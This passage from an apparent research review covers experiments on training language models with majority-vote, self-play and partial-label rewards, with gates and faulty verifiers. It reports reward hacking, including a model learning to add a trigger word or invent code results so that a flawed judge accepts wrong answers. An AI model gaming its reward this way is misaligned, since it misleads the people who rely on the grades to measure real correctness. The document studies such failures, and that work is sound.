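Training by majority vote can do damage before accuracy falls, by removing the variety in a model's answers that might later correct a mistake. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on 30 competition problems. Before training, the model was right 10 percent of the time on a single try, and at least one of sixteen tries was right on 32.4 percent of these problems. After training, both figures were 16.7 percent, so single answers had improved but extra tries no longer helped.

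Their alternative, EVOL-RL, keeps the majority vote but also rewards unusual reasoning. An answer that agrees with the majority gets a reward between 0.5 and 1, and one that disagrees gets between −1 and −0.5. Within each group, the reward is higher for answers whose reasoning differs more from the others. Two other changes to the training method help preserve rare answers. On a new set of competition problems, the model trained with EVOL-RL was right 17.1 percent of the time with one try and 42.0 percent with sixteen. The model trained with plain majority voting scored 4.6 and 18.5 percent, both lower than the untrained model.

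EVOL-RL also did better than four other label-free methods on most of the comparisons under matched settings. But it has the same basic weakness, because a wrong answer that wins the vote always gets a higher reward than a right answer that loses, however original the right answer is. Variety keeps the right answer available, so it could win a later vote, but nothing in the reward identifies it as correct.

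### What a check rate of zero can measure

These experiments show how fast a loop drifts when nobody corrects it. In Wilson and colleagues' run, the gap grew by about 0.003 per step, three times the rate assumed in the earlier example of checks at fixed intervals. Other runs stayed stable for hundreds of steps, so a developer would need to measure the rate for each model and set of problems. People wrote the problems, so the experiments don't show how fast a loop drifts when the model writes its own tasks and no data gate screens them. The main limitation is that the rewards contained either no ground truth or, in the control runs, only ground truth, so the results can't show how small a share of true grades would have stopped the drift.

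## Experiments with a little ground truth: how small a supply is enough

Most developers can get true answers for some of their training questions, but not all. Since late 2025, several groups have tested training with true answers for anywhere from 1 percent to about half of a dataset. In some of these experiments, a few thousand true answers worked as well as ten times as many. How the researchers used the answers mattered at least as much as how many they had, because simply adding them to a self-graded run barely helped.

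### Human examples in self-play

Yu and colleagues compared R-Few with R-Zero and General-Reasoner. R-Few adds a small pool of human examples to self-play. The pool comes from a set of 232,000 human-labelled questions, and General-Reasoner was trained on the full set. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

| Training | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 8 billion parameters |
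|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero (answers from running code) | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero (no outside answers) | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE (answers from documents) | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner (all the human data) | 54.3 | 56.0 |

On the larger model, R-Few closed about 60 percent of the gap between R-Zero and General-Reasoner with 1 percent of the human data, and it passed General-Reasoner with 5 percent. On the smaller model, it closed only 28 percent of the gap with 1 percent of the data and 41 percent with 5 percent. R-Few's lead on the larger model comes from a single benchmark of competition problems, where it scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner scored 64.8. On the other eight benchmarks, R-Few averaged 54.8 and General-Reasoner averaged 54.9.

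The proposer sees a few human examples before it writes a question, and the solver also practises on them. The solver tries each human and self-written question eight times, and trains on those where its success rate is between 30 and 70 percent. Human questions count double in the reward, and the majority vote still grades the self-written ones.

The 1 and 5 percent figures are shares of the human dataset, not check rates. The solver trained for 100 steps of 512 questions each, a total of 51,200. The larger pool of 11,600 human examples could make up more than a fifth of that training even if each example appeared only once.

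Yu and colleagues also tracked how the proposer's questions changed. In R-Zero, a measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It later recovered, but only because the questions became extremely long, and longer text contains more distinct pairs. In R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable. The questions became harder in both systems, though in R-Zero this was mainly because they were longer. These measurements cover only the questions, so they don't show whether the human examples also kept the majority vote accurate.

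It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the human examples. R-Few led R-Zero by 3.4 points in mathematics, but it also has a difficulty filter and a warm-up that trains the proposer to use the required format. Removing either one lowered performance by 1.9 points, and leaving the proposer untrained lowered it by 3.0. None of these tests removed only the human examples.

Human examples from one field helped most with questions from the same field, although examples from mathematics helped in several others. The low scores of Absolute Zero, which trains only on programming tasks, are consistent with this. On these benchmarks, about 2,300 human examples from many fields helped more than checking every answer in one field.

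### Answers taken from documents

SPICE needs no human labels, because its proposer reads a passage from a large collection of documents and writes a question that the passage answers. The solver gets a reward of 1 for giving the answer in the document. The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's sampled answers are right, which corresponds to a variance of 0.25. When 90 percent are right, the proposer's reward is only 0.28.

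Every question in SPICE therefore has an answer from outside the loop, but this ground truth is weaker than a trusted label. A document may be wrong, or the proposer may misread it, and a solver that started as the same model may tend to make the same mistake. On the smaller model, SPICE beat the version of R-Few that used 5 percent human data, but it lost to that version on the larger model. Yu and colleagues copied the scores for SPICE and Absolute Zero from SPICE's own report instead of rerunning the systems, so differences of a point or so mean little.

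### Why adding labels does so little

Other researchers took problems that people had written and hid most of the answers. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way and measured its average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. Training on 1,000 problems with known answers gave 39.4 percent. The best of four methods that used no known answers reached 38.3 percent after training on 45,000 problems.

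They then combined the two approaches by training the model on the 1,000 labelled problems and 3,000 unlabelled ones, with rewards for agreement or confidence on the unlabelled problems. Accuracy was between 39.2 and 40.0 percent, depending on the type of reward, so the 3,000 extra problems added at most 0.6 points.

Two later studies had similar results with other models. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labelled 10 percent of the problems in a majority-voting run, and accuracy rose from 42.7 to 43.2 percent. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) labelled a random 20 percent, which changed the average scores of four models by −1.1 to +0.1 points.

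This is because each label corrects the reward only on its own problem. The majority vote still grades all the others, and wherever it is wrong, training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In the earlier calculation of how many true grades can outweigh a bad judge, the true grades were spread over answers to every kind of question. Here the unlabelled problems get no true grades, so the labels help there only through what the model learns on the labelled problems.

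Wang and colleagues confirmed that wrong votes cause training to collapse. They used the answer key to exclude problems on which the vote was wrong and kept the other votes as rewards, and training no longer collapsed. A developer without a full answer key can't do this directly, but can use a few labels to estimate which votes are wrong.

### Labels that decide which votes to trust

TraPO, Yang and colleagues' method, makes this estimate from how the model's answers change during training. Each time the model has gone through the problems, TraPO records a pass rate for every problem. For a labelled problem, this is the share of the model's eight answers that match the answer key. For an unlabelled problem, it is the share that match the majority answer. At first, the model trains only on labelled problems. TraPO then compares each unlabelled problem's pass-rate history with the average history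 of the trusted problems, and adds the most similar problems to the training set.

Suppose the average pass rate on trusted problems goes from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two pass-rate histories, which is 1 if they are proportional. An unlabelled problem that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.997, while one that goes from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2 scores 0.69. But a problem that stays at 0.9 throughout scores 0.95, even if the model is confidently wrong about it. The method is therefore better at detecting unstable votes than steady errors.

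With the same 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, TraPO reached 42.6 percent. The gain came from how TraPO selects unlabelled problems. In a separate comparison, training on the 30 percent it ranked highest gave 41.8 percent, and training on a random 30 percent gave 39.7 percent. Using all the unlabelled problems gave 39.2 percent, slightly less than using none. TraPO needs fewer labels than fully labelled training but no less computing. With 4,000 problems, both took about 26 hours on eight processors, while label-free training took 7 hours.

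Zhu and colleagues found that TraPO rejects too many correct majority votes. About 82 percent of the votes it accepted were right, but it accepted only 12 percent of all the right votes. Their method, GeoMin, instead uses the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. GeoMin uses the labelled problems to estimate the typical direction after a right answer and after a wrong one. It accepts a majority vote if the states for the majority answers point in the right-answer direction and the states for the other answers point in the wrong-answer direction. Nearly 90 percent of the votes it accepted were right, and it accepted 88.5 percent of all the right votes.

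With labels for 10 percent of the problems, GeoMin scored 47.9 percent in mathematics, compared with 43.8 for TraPO and 46.7 for training with every label. With labels for 1 percent, it still scored 44.2. In general reasoning, GeoMin scored 69.5 with 10 percent of the labels, compared with 70.0 for training with every label.

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mathematics scores for both methods, but the teams overlap, so this is not an independent replication. The paper also includes a test outside mathematics, in which a model learned to assign online borrowers to credit-limit bands from 500 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Scores were set relative to training on the labelled cases alone, which counted as 100. Adding the unlabelled cases gave 97 with majority voting, 111 with TraPO and 114 with GeoMin. The pattern matches the one in mathematics, though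 the models' actual accuracy can't be worked out from these relative scores.

### The number of labels and their share

Yang and colleagues also varied the total number of problems and the share that had labels. The table rearranges some of their results by number of labels.

| Labelled problems | Unlabelled problems | Share with labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 50% | 39.1% |
| 500 | 1,500 | 25% | 41.0% |
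| 500 | 3,500 | 12.5% | 41.7% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 41.5% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 25% | 42.6% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 43.8% |
| 2,000 | 14,000 | 12.5% | 44.1% |

With the number of labels fixed, accuracy rose as the labeled share of problems fell, because the model had more problems to learn from. This fits the earlier mathematics, in which the number of checks mattered more than the check rate. But the gain depends on using the labels to select votes, since unselected votes added almost nothing. Some of the differences are also small. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 1,000-label run three times, the results varied by about 0.4 points.

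TraPO, with 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, scored 45.6 percent, about the same as training on 45,000 labelled problems (45.5 percent). But training on 4,000 labelled problems alone already scored 43.1 percent, so the other 41,000 labels added only 2.4 points even without TraPO. In the GeoMin experiments, a version that used only the labelled tenth of the problems scored about 46.2 percent, 1.7 points below the full method and only half a point below training with every label. Yang and colleagues suggest that many passes over a small set can teach a model more than a few passes over a large one. Matching full labelling is therefore an easier test than it sounds, and a developer whose model keeps improving with more labels may not be able to do without as many.

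Another reason for caution is that these scores come from the best moment of each run. Yang and colleagues chose that moment with a separate validation set, and Wang and colleagues also say they aim for the performance of the best saved model. A run that peaks and then collapses can still get a good score, and the label counts leave out the ground truth in a validation set. On Llama-3.1-8B, label-free training collapsed within tens of steps while TraPO kept improving, but TraPO ended at only 20.7 percent, and training with twice as many labels did no better. Yang and colleagues recommend the method mainly for models that learn well from labelled data, because otherwise the labels are a poor guide to which votes to trust.

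### Buying labels where the vote does the most harm

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the labelled problems at random. Wang and colleagues instead let the training program select which problems to have labelled, up to 20 percent of each batch. Of these designs, theirs is the closest to an arbitrageur looking for the largest mispricing.

They score each problem by how much the true answer would change the advantages that the model learns from. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the earlier example, eleven of sixteen answers were 42 and five were 37. If 42 is correct, a label changes nothing and the score is 0. If 37 is correct, every advantage changes sign and the score is 8, the highest possible. If neither is correct, all sixteen answers get the same grade, so the label sets every advantage to zero and the score is 4. A label is therefore most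 valuable when the model already produces the right answer but gives a wrong one more often.

Calculating this score requires the true answer, so the method, called CARE, predicts the score with two small neural networks. One estimates whether the majority vote is right, and the other estimates how much harm the vote does if it is wrong. Both use the model's internal state, the answer lengths and the vote split, and they keep learning from the labels the program obtains. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of competition-style problems.

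| Model | Majority vote only | 20% labels, random | 20% labels, CARE | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 26.3% | 26.2% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

CARE gained between 2.5 and 7.1 points over majority voting, while the same number of random labels gained nothing. On the smallest model, raising the budget to 40 percent matched full labelling. The method also worked on logic puzzles, where the smallest model scored 3.6 percent with majority voting, 6.4 with random labels and 21.0 with CARE.

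Choosing the right problems to label explains only part of this gain, because CARE also throws away many of the votes. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, it labelled 20 percent of the problems, kept the majority vote on 25 percent, and dropped the other 55 percent. True answers were therefore available for 44 percent of the problems these models learned from, and for 67 percent in the case of the smallest model. Dropping votes helped the other methods too. When the problems to label were picked at random, models trained only on those problems did better than models that also learned from the votes on the rest. CARE also beat a reference method that used the true scores to choose which problems to label but kept all the remaining votes. The choice of problems still mattered, since accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues chose at random which of the doubtful problems to label.

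CARE can miss errors that random checks could catch, because it requests labels only for problems where it already rates the vote as unreliable, and it learns only from those labels. If it wrongly rates the vote as reliable on some kind of problem, no label will directly show the mistake. Using a small part of the label budget to check a random sample of the votes it rates as reliable would reveal such errors. The budget is also fixed, so a batch with many harmful votes gets no more labels than a batch with few.

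A simpler approach is to choose which problems to label before training starts. In the DE-Venus tests, Yang and colleagues used PivotTrace, which ranks problems by how often the model seems to change course in its reasoning. It uses a small labelled sample to check how this ranking relates to accuracy, then discards the easiest problems, sends the hardest to people for labelling, and grades the rest by majority vote. With 29 percent of the problems labelled and 42 percent discarded, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.5 percent, 0.3 points more than when trained on the full labelled set. This approach can't adjust for errors that appear during training, but it lets people do all the labelling before the run.

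### Ground truth supplied once, to the judge

A developer can also use all the labels to adjust the judge and make no further checks during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* did this with a judge that states the probability that an answer is correct. The paper corrected these probabilities by multiplying the log odds by one number and adding another, with both numbers chosen to fit the labels. If the first number is 0.5 and the second is 0, a stated probability of 95 percent becomes 81 percent.

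For the training runs, the two numbers came from 1,024 labelled answers by other models, although about a hundred labels were enough in separate tests. The judge then graded 25,600 answers over 100 training steps with no further correction. The trained model improved as much as it did when graded with the answer key. Random rewards improved it by only 0.65 points, so the gain came from the judge's grades.

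The study also graded every answer against the answer key but did not use these grades in training. The difference between the judge's probabilities and the true results stayed stable, which is more direct evidence against detachment than a benchmark score. The exception was the run on problems the model mostly failed, where the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct but only 17 percent were correct.

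This result probably doesn't carry over to a model that grades itself. The judge had 26 billion parameters and the model in training had 1.7 billion, so the judge could solve many problems that the model could not. The company that ran the study also built the judge. Training lasted only 100 steps, and some of the label-free runs described earlier didn't start declining until several hundred steps in.

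GeoMin shows why a judge that relies on the model's own internal state needs labels throughout training. In the untrained model, the internal states for right and wrong answers did not yet point in different directions, so a judge fitted at the start would have had no difference to learn. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained on labelled problems first, and skipping this stage lowered performance by 3.7 points. They then re-estimated the two directions at every step, because training kept changing the model's internal state. They reused the same labelled problems each time, but the model's answers were new, so one set of labels could keep correcting the judge throughout the run.

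## Experiments on where truth enters and what happens when checks are wrong

In most of the experiments so far, ground truth entered through the reward on answers or through the judge. It can also enter earlier, through a data gate that keeps bad tasks out of training. Pu and colleagues switched each of these routes on and off in the same self-play loop, and the gate made by far the larger difference. Other researchers kept the tasks fixed and deliberately gave some answers wrong grades to see how much harm a faulty check does, but their results seem to conflict.

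### Seven versions of one loop

Pu and colleagues trained a single model, Qwen3-4B-Base, as both the proposer of short programs and the solver that predicted their output. At each training step, the solver gave sixteen answers to each of eight tasks.

The solver's reward was either grounded, with 1 for the program's true output and 0 for anything else, or based only on agreement among the sixteen answers. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate on eight new attempts, where success meant giving the true output if the proposer was grounded and the output the proposer had claimed if it was not. With the gate on, programs had to pass the two-run test described earlier; with it off, the system admitted anything it could parse.

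The experiments covered seven of the eight possible combinations on two tasks, one in Python and the other in a toy language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. In the toy language, ADD(MUL(x, y), x) gives 15 if x is 3 and y is 4. The table shows accuracy on test questions after training.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
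| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, the model learned in every run with the gate on and collapsed in every run with it off. The same happened on two related tests, predicting a program's input and writing code. Giving the solver true grades raised accuracy by only 0.04 with the gate on and didn't prevent collapse with it off.

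The gateless Python runs failed in two ways. Where the solver was rewarded for agreement, the judge–truth gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning that nearly all the answers agreed and nearly all were wrong. Where the solver received true grades, the trouble came from programs whose output could change between runs. A Python program that prints a set of words, for instance, may print them in a different order each time. The recorded output is then only one of several possible outputs, so a solver that understands the program perfectly can still get a 0. Pu and colleagues report that such programs filled the training pool until the true grades carried little information. This is a better explanation for why the model stopped learning than for the fall from 0.14 to almost zero, so something else may have contributed.

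In the toy language, every valid expression has exactly one answer, so the language already ensures much of what the gate is meant to ensure. Solvers graded against true answers stayed close to their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement still got worse. With 150 test expressions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.04. The fall to 0.18 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 0.58 without a gate and 0.60 with one is too small to distinguish from chance.

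### Why a truthful proposer sped up the collapse

Of the two Python runs that had no gate and rewarded the solver for agreement, the one with the grounded proposer collapsed sooner. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. A proposer whose reward depends on true outputs tends to write clean programs with definite answers. They argue that unanimous agreement is easiest for the solver to reach on such programs, presumably because its answers vary less to begin with.

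The solver never benefits from the information about correctness in the proposer's reward, because it gets the same reward for agreeing on a wrong output as on the right one. The proposer earns the most when the solver is always wrong, so its reward gives it no incentive to write different tasks when the solver is stuck on one false answer.

The evidence for the explanation is weak. Pu and colleagues also write that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which suggests the opposite. In the toy language, the solver with the grounded proposer ended with higher accuracy than the other solver (0.38 against 0.18). With the gate on, the same pairing reached 0.67 in Python, so a truthful proposer does no harm by itself.

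### How much the gate proves

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable, whatever the reward. But in their experiment, the gate was a ground-truth check on every task. It ran each program, so the system already had the right answer, and withholding it from the solver saved nothing. The result is more useful when it is much easier to tell that a question has a definite answer than to find that answer, as is often true in mathematics.

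It also conflicts with the label-free experiments described earlier, in which majority voting drifted away from the correct answers even though people had written the problems and nearly all had definite answers. The gated runs may have been too short to show the same failure. They lasted at most 700 steps of eight tasks, or 5,600 tasks, while the model in Shafayat and colleagues' run peaked only after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The gated runs also came to depend on repeated tasks. In a fully grounded run, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer supplied new problems. It learned more slowly until step 440 while the proposer replayed old ones, and then hardly at all. In an ungrounded run, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's late tasks entered the pool. Small sets of repeated problems were unusually safe in the experiments by He and colleagues, so repetition may account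 for some of the gated runs' stability.

Pu and colleagues used one small model and report no repeats with different random seeds, so smaller differences in their results could be due to chance. The difference between 0.67 and almost zero, which appeared in all four gateless runs, is too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

### A gate that leaks

They then made the gate leak, so that valid tasks always passed and each invalid task passed with a fixed probability. Neither role received true grades. A 5 percent leak raised the gap between reward and accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on test questions of the same kind fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. That accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20 percent leak, but it was 0.004 with a 40 percent leak.

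An average over several kinds of test hid the collapse. With a 40 percent leak, the average was 0.329, slightly above the 0.313 measured before training. A developer who compared it only with the starting value would have seen nothing wrong, although the strict gate had raised the same average to 0.619.

The leak rate is the share of invalid tasks that get through, which can differ greatly from the share of the training pool that is invalid. If half of 100 proposed tasks are invalid, a 5 percent leak admits 2.5 of them on average alongside 50 valid ones, so about 5 percent of the pool is invalid. If 90 of the 100 are invalid, the same leak admits 4.5 alongside only 10 valid tasks, and the invalid share is 31 percent. The invalid share of the pool therefore rises as the proposer writes more invalid tasks, even if the leak rate stays the same. An admitted task with no definite answer probably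 also earns an ungrounded proposer a high reward, since the solver will seldom match the output the proposer gave.

Pu and colleagues describe this as a feedback cycle in which bad tasks change what the proposer writes next. They compare it with Rad and colleagues' theorem on Youden's J. A gate with a 40 percent leak has a J of 0.6, far above zero, but training still collapsed. The comparison is loose because the theorem concerns grades on answers to fixed tasks.

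Relaxing a strict gate once the model is stable can still lower accuracy much later. Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5 percent leak. Until step 400, the run looked the same as one that had stayed strict, so an audit 250 steps after the change would have found nothing. By step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run, and at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686.

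The same leak did surprisingly little damage when it was there from the start. Late loosening may be worse, but the difference could also be chance, since each figure comes from a single run and the loosened run had begun to recover by step 500.

Other recent systems also depend on gates. In *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026), the solver trains on a self-written problem only after the problem has passed a validity filter. In *Explorer-Zero*, the share of proposals that passed a rule-based filter rose from about 45 to about 80 percent during training. Among other things, the filter required a list of subtasks with no repeats, and it rejected descriptions that mentioned applications the proposer had not used. The proposer learned to satisfy these rules, but we can't tell from the acceptance rate whether its tasks also became better.

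A real gate also lets some bad programs through, but not at random like the leak in the experiment. A program that prints one of two words at random passes the two-run test half of the time. One that prints the current date nearly always passes, but its answer is wrong the next day.

### Wrong grades on fixed tasks

When people write the tasks, a wrong grade can't change which tasks come next. Even in this simpler case, three studies reach different conclusions about how accurate the grades must be for training to work.

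Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 374 short Python problems and graded its programs with unit tests. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they reversed all of its grades together with a fixed probability. At error rates up to 20 percent, the average test score on new problems stayed within 1 point of the 89.0 percent reached with correct grades. At 30 percent it was 2 points lower, and at 40 percent and above it dropped substantially. Other papers cite this work for a tolerance of 15 percent, but the current version gives no general threshold. The experiment is too small to establish one, with only 90 test problems and three to six runs per setting. At 20 percent, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

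Such errors do little harm because the average update still points in the right direction. Reversing every grade in a group reverses every advantage, so an error rate of p shrinks the average update to 1 − 2p times its normal size. At an error rate of 20 percent, a problem that comes up ten times gets about eight correct updates and two reversed ones, which leaves the average update at 60 percent of its normal size. Reversing the grades of single answers did more damage. At an error rate of 10 percent, the best score was 86.4 percent, compared with 89.1 percent when whole groups of grades were reversed, though the 86.4 figure comes from only two runs.

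Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested errors that stay the same by replacing the correct answers to some mathematics problems with wrong answers that the untrained model had produced. An earlier study had reported good results from training on wrong answers alone, but Zhu and Kang rechecked its data and removed 16.4 percent of the "wrong" answers, mostly because they were actually right. With those removed, wrong labels on 10 percent of the problems lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Wrong labels on all of them lowered it by 9.8 points, leaving the model no better than one rewarded merely for putting its final answer in a box.

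Zhu and Kang describe the cause as a confirmation-bias loop. The model already tended to give these wrong answers, so it found them easily and earned about two and a half times as much reward from them as from the correct ones. It then became more certain of them and explored less. A method that corrects for a known error rate did not help, even when they gave it the true rate, because it assumes that errors don't depend on the question.

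Errors made by people had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 questions from a widely used set on writing database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 percent less accurate when trained on the original answers than on the corrected ones.

Rahman and colleagues introduced errors in almost the same way, but most of their models still performed well with far more wrong labels. They drew 96 answers to a problem and replaced the correct label with the most common wrong answer. When up to 30 percent of the labels were wrong, performance stayed close to normal in most settings. Qwen models still did well in mathematics and science when 70 percent were wrong. Llama models, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, began to get worse at 50 percent. In mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same at every error rate, which suggests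 that it memorised whatever labels it received.

### Which disagreements are real

At low error rates, the three studies hardly conflict. The 1.5-point loss that Zhu and Kang found at a 10 percent error rate would fit within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results, and Rahman and colleagues might call it close to normal.

At high error rates, how the researchers made the errors matters more. If half of all grades are reversed at random, the updates on every problem cancel out on average. If half of the problems instead have a permanently wrong answer, the model still gets correct training on the other half every time. Persistent errors can therefore be less harmful than random ones at very high rates, even though they never average out.

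Rahman and colleagues found much more tolerance for errors than Zhu and Kang did, and how the errors were made can't explain the difference. Part of it may come from the choice of problems, because Rahman and colleagues kept only those that the model sometimes solved. They also used an automatic checker to decide which answers were wrong, so some of their "wrong" labels may have been right, as some were in the data that Zhu and Kang cleaned.

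Tolerance of wrong grades also depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent with the grades of 40 percent of questions flipped, compared with 75.9 percent without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent flipped. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the literature may overstate how well other models tolerate wrong grades. Some Qwen models may also have already seen the test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of more than half the problems in a standard mathematics test when given the first 60 percent of each, while a Llama model could do so for about 4 percent.

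### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the model can find the error and repeat it. Two experiments show the difference.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that the model did not learn to exploit. A popular set of Python problems comes with about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these problems, five times with the original tests and five times with about a hundred stricter tests per problem. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new problems. The share of wrongly accepted programs was as high at the start of training as at the end, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. In this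 report's terms, there was a judge–truth gap but no detachment. Two other small models gave similar results, but Zhang makes no claim beyond 400 steps and models of this size.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested grading errors that a model could trigger at will. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a judge that graded correctly except that it also accepted any wrong answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start its answers with it and otherwise reasoned normally. Its accuracy rose to 64.3 percent and then stalled, because every answer already earned full reward. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent the result. Its accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct judge.

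Youden's J could not have revealed this problem, because the judge accepted all right answers and only some wrong ones, so its J was never negative. Suppose ordinary answers are right 20 percent of the time and the judge gives them an average grade of 0.2, while answers with invented code are right 1 percent of the time and the judge gives them a grade of 1. Training then makes the code answers more common, and accuracy falls towards 1 percent.

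The initial error rate is also a poor guide to how training will go. In another test, the judge accepted any answer within a certain distance of the truth. Egashira and colleagues then made it accept near misses on only one side of the truth, which halved the range of accepted errors. Training went worse, probably because the errors now all pushed the model in the same direction. Chance also affects the outcome. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a language-model judge had a weakness nobody had planted, and five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

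Plesner and colleagues saw signs of the same problem when they replaced the unit tests with a language model as judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1 percent. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4 percent after 39 steps and then fell to 65.2 percent, while the judge's grades kept rising. They ran each judge only once.

| Study | Source of the wrong grades | Effect on true performance |
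|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Random reversals, redrawn each time | About 2 points lost at a 30% error rate |
| Zhu and Kang | The model's own wrong answers used as labels | 1.5 points lost at 10%, 9.8 at 100% |
| Rahman and colleagues | The model's most common wrong answer used as the label | Little lost at 30%; losses from 50% in some settings |
| Zhang | Weak unit tests | Almost none in 400 steps |
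| Egashira and colleagues | A word that makes any answer acceptable | A plateau or a collapse, depending on the word |

Egashira and colleagues also tested how many correct checks would repair the damage by replacing the faulty judge with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect judge on one step in ten mostly removed the plateau, though training was still slower. The same rate only delayed the collapse, while using the perfect judge on one step in two prevented it. For the same model and the same sums, the necessary check rate was therefore at most 10 percent for one fault and more than 10 percent for another, depending on which word the faulty judge rewarded.

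Even frequent checks rarely stopped the model from using the word. In most cases it learned to combine the word with correct reasoning. The faulty judge then accepted everything, so the model learned only on the steps with a perfect judge.

### Why a small leak can hurt when a few labels help

In Pu and colleagues' loop, a 5 percent chance of an invalid task getting past the gate more than doubled the training gap. R-Few improved with human examples equal to just 1 percent of a larger human dataset, but that figure measures the amount of data, so it isn't comparable to the 5 percent leak rate.

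Leaks and human examples also act in opposite directions. A leak lets the loop's own errors back into training, and the loop can produce any number of them. If the proposer writes ten times as many invalid tasks, ten times as many get through, even though the gate's error rate hasn't changed. Human examples stay just as accurate if the model gets worse, and R-Few gave them extra weight, so they kept some influence however many questions the proposer wrote.

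This doesn't show that a few labels can fix a leaking gate. In the experiments described earlier, randomly chosen labels added almost nothing to a majority vote. R-Few's human examples may have helped more because they also shaped the proposer's questions. No one has yet tested adding a few human examples to self-play with a leaking gate.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general reason to keep some checks outside the loop. They prove that developers generally cannot detect the wrong answers a judge accepts from what they normally observe during training. Feedback from audits can reduce these errors and increase correct answers, but only if the correction is stronger than the push from the judge's reward. In their experiments, which included a language model, auditing only some of the answers was enough.

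For a gate, the equivalent is to check a random sample of the tasks it has admitted. If 100 such tasks are all valid, the invalid share of the pool is probably below 3 percent. A developer would have to repeat the check during the run, because the proposer keeps changing and because the damage in Pu and colleagues' late-loosening test took more than 250 steps to appear.

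## Laboratory markets: what happens when traders seldom meet fundamental value

Finance theory predicts that prices drift when traders care more about the next price than about what an asset will finally pay. This is hard to test on stock exchanges because nobody knows for certain what a share is worth. In a laboratory market, the experimenter invents the asset and therefore knows its fundamental value exactly. The experimenter can also decide how directly that value affects what traders earn, which is roughly like setting the check rate in a training run.

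### Bubbles among traders who know the value

In the classic design, which Smith, Suchanek and Williams published in 1988, people trade a share over 15 periods. The share pays a random dividend after each period, and everyone knows how the dividends are drawn. If the average dividend is 24 cents, the share is worth $3.60 before the first dividend and 24 cents before the last. Yet prices tend to rise far above this value and then crash back towards it near the end. Other experimenters have reproduced this pattern many times.

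Bubbles also form in very large groups. In *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments*, Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2019) describe three classroom markets with 244, 304 and 310 participants. A large bubble formed in all three, even though the organisers told everyone the fundamental value in every trading round. A trader who knows that a share is worth $2 may still pay $3 for it in the hope of selling it for $4. The students traded for extra course credit over eight weeks, however, so they may not have taken the trading very seriously.

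### Traders who leave before the asset pays

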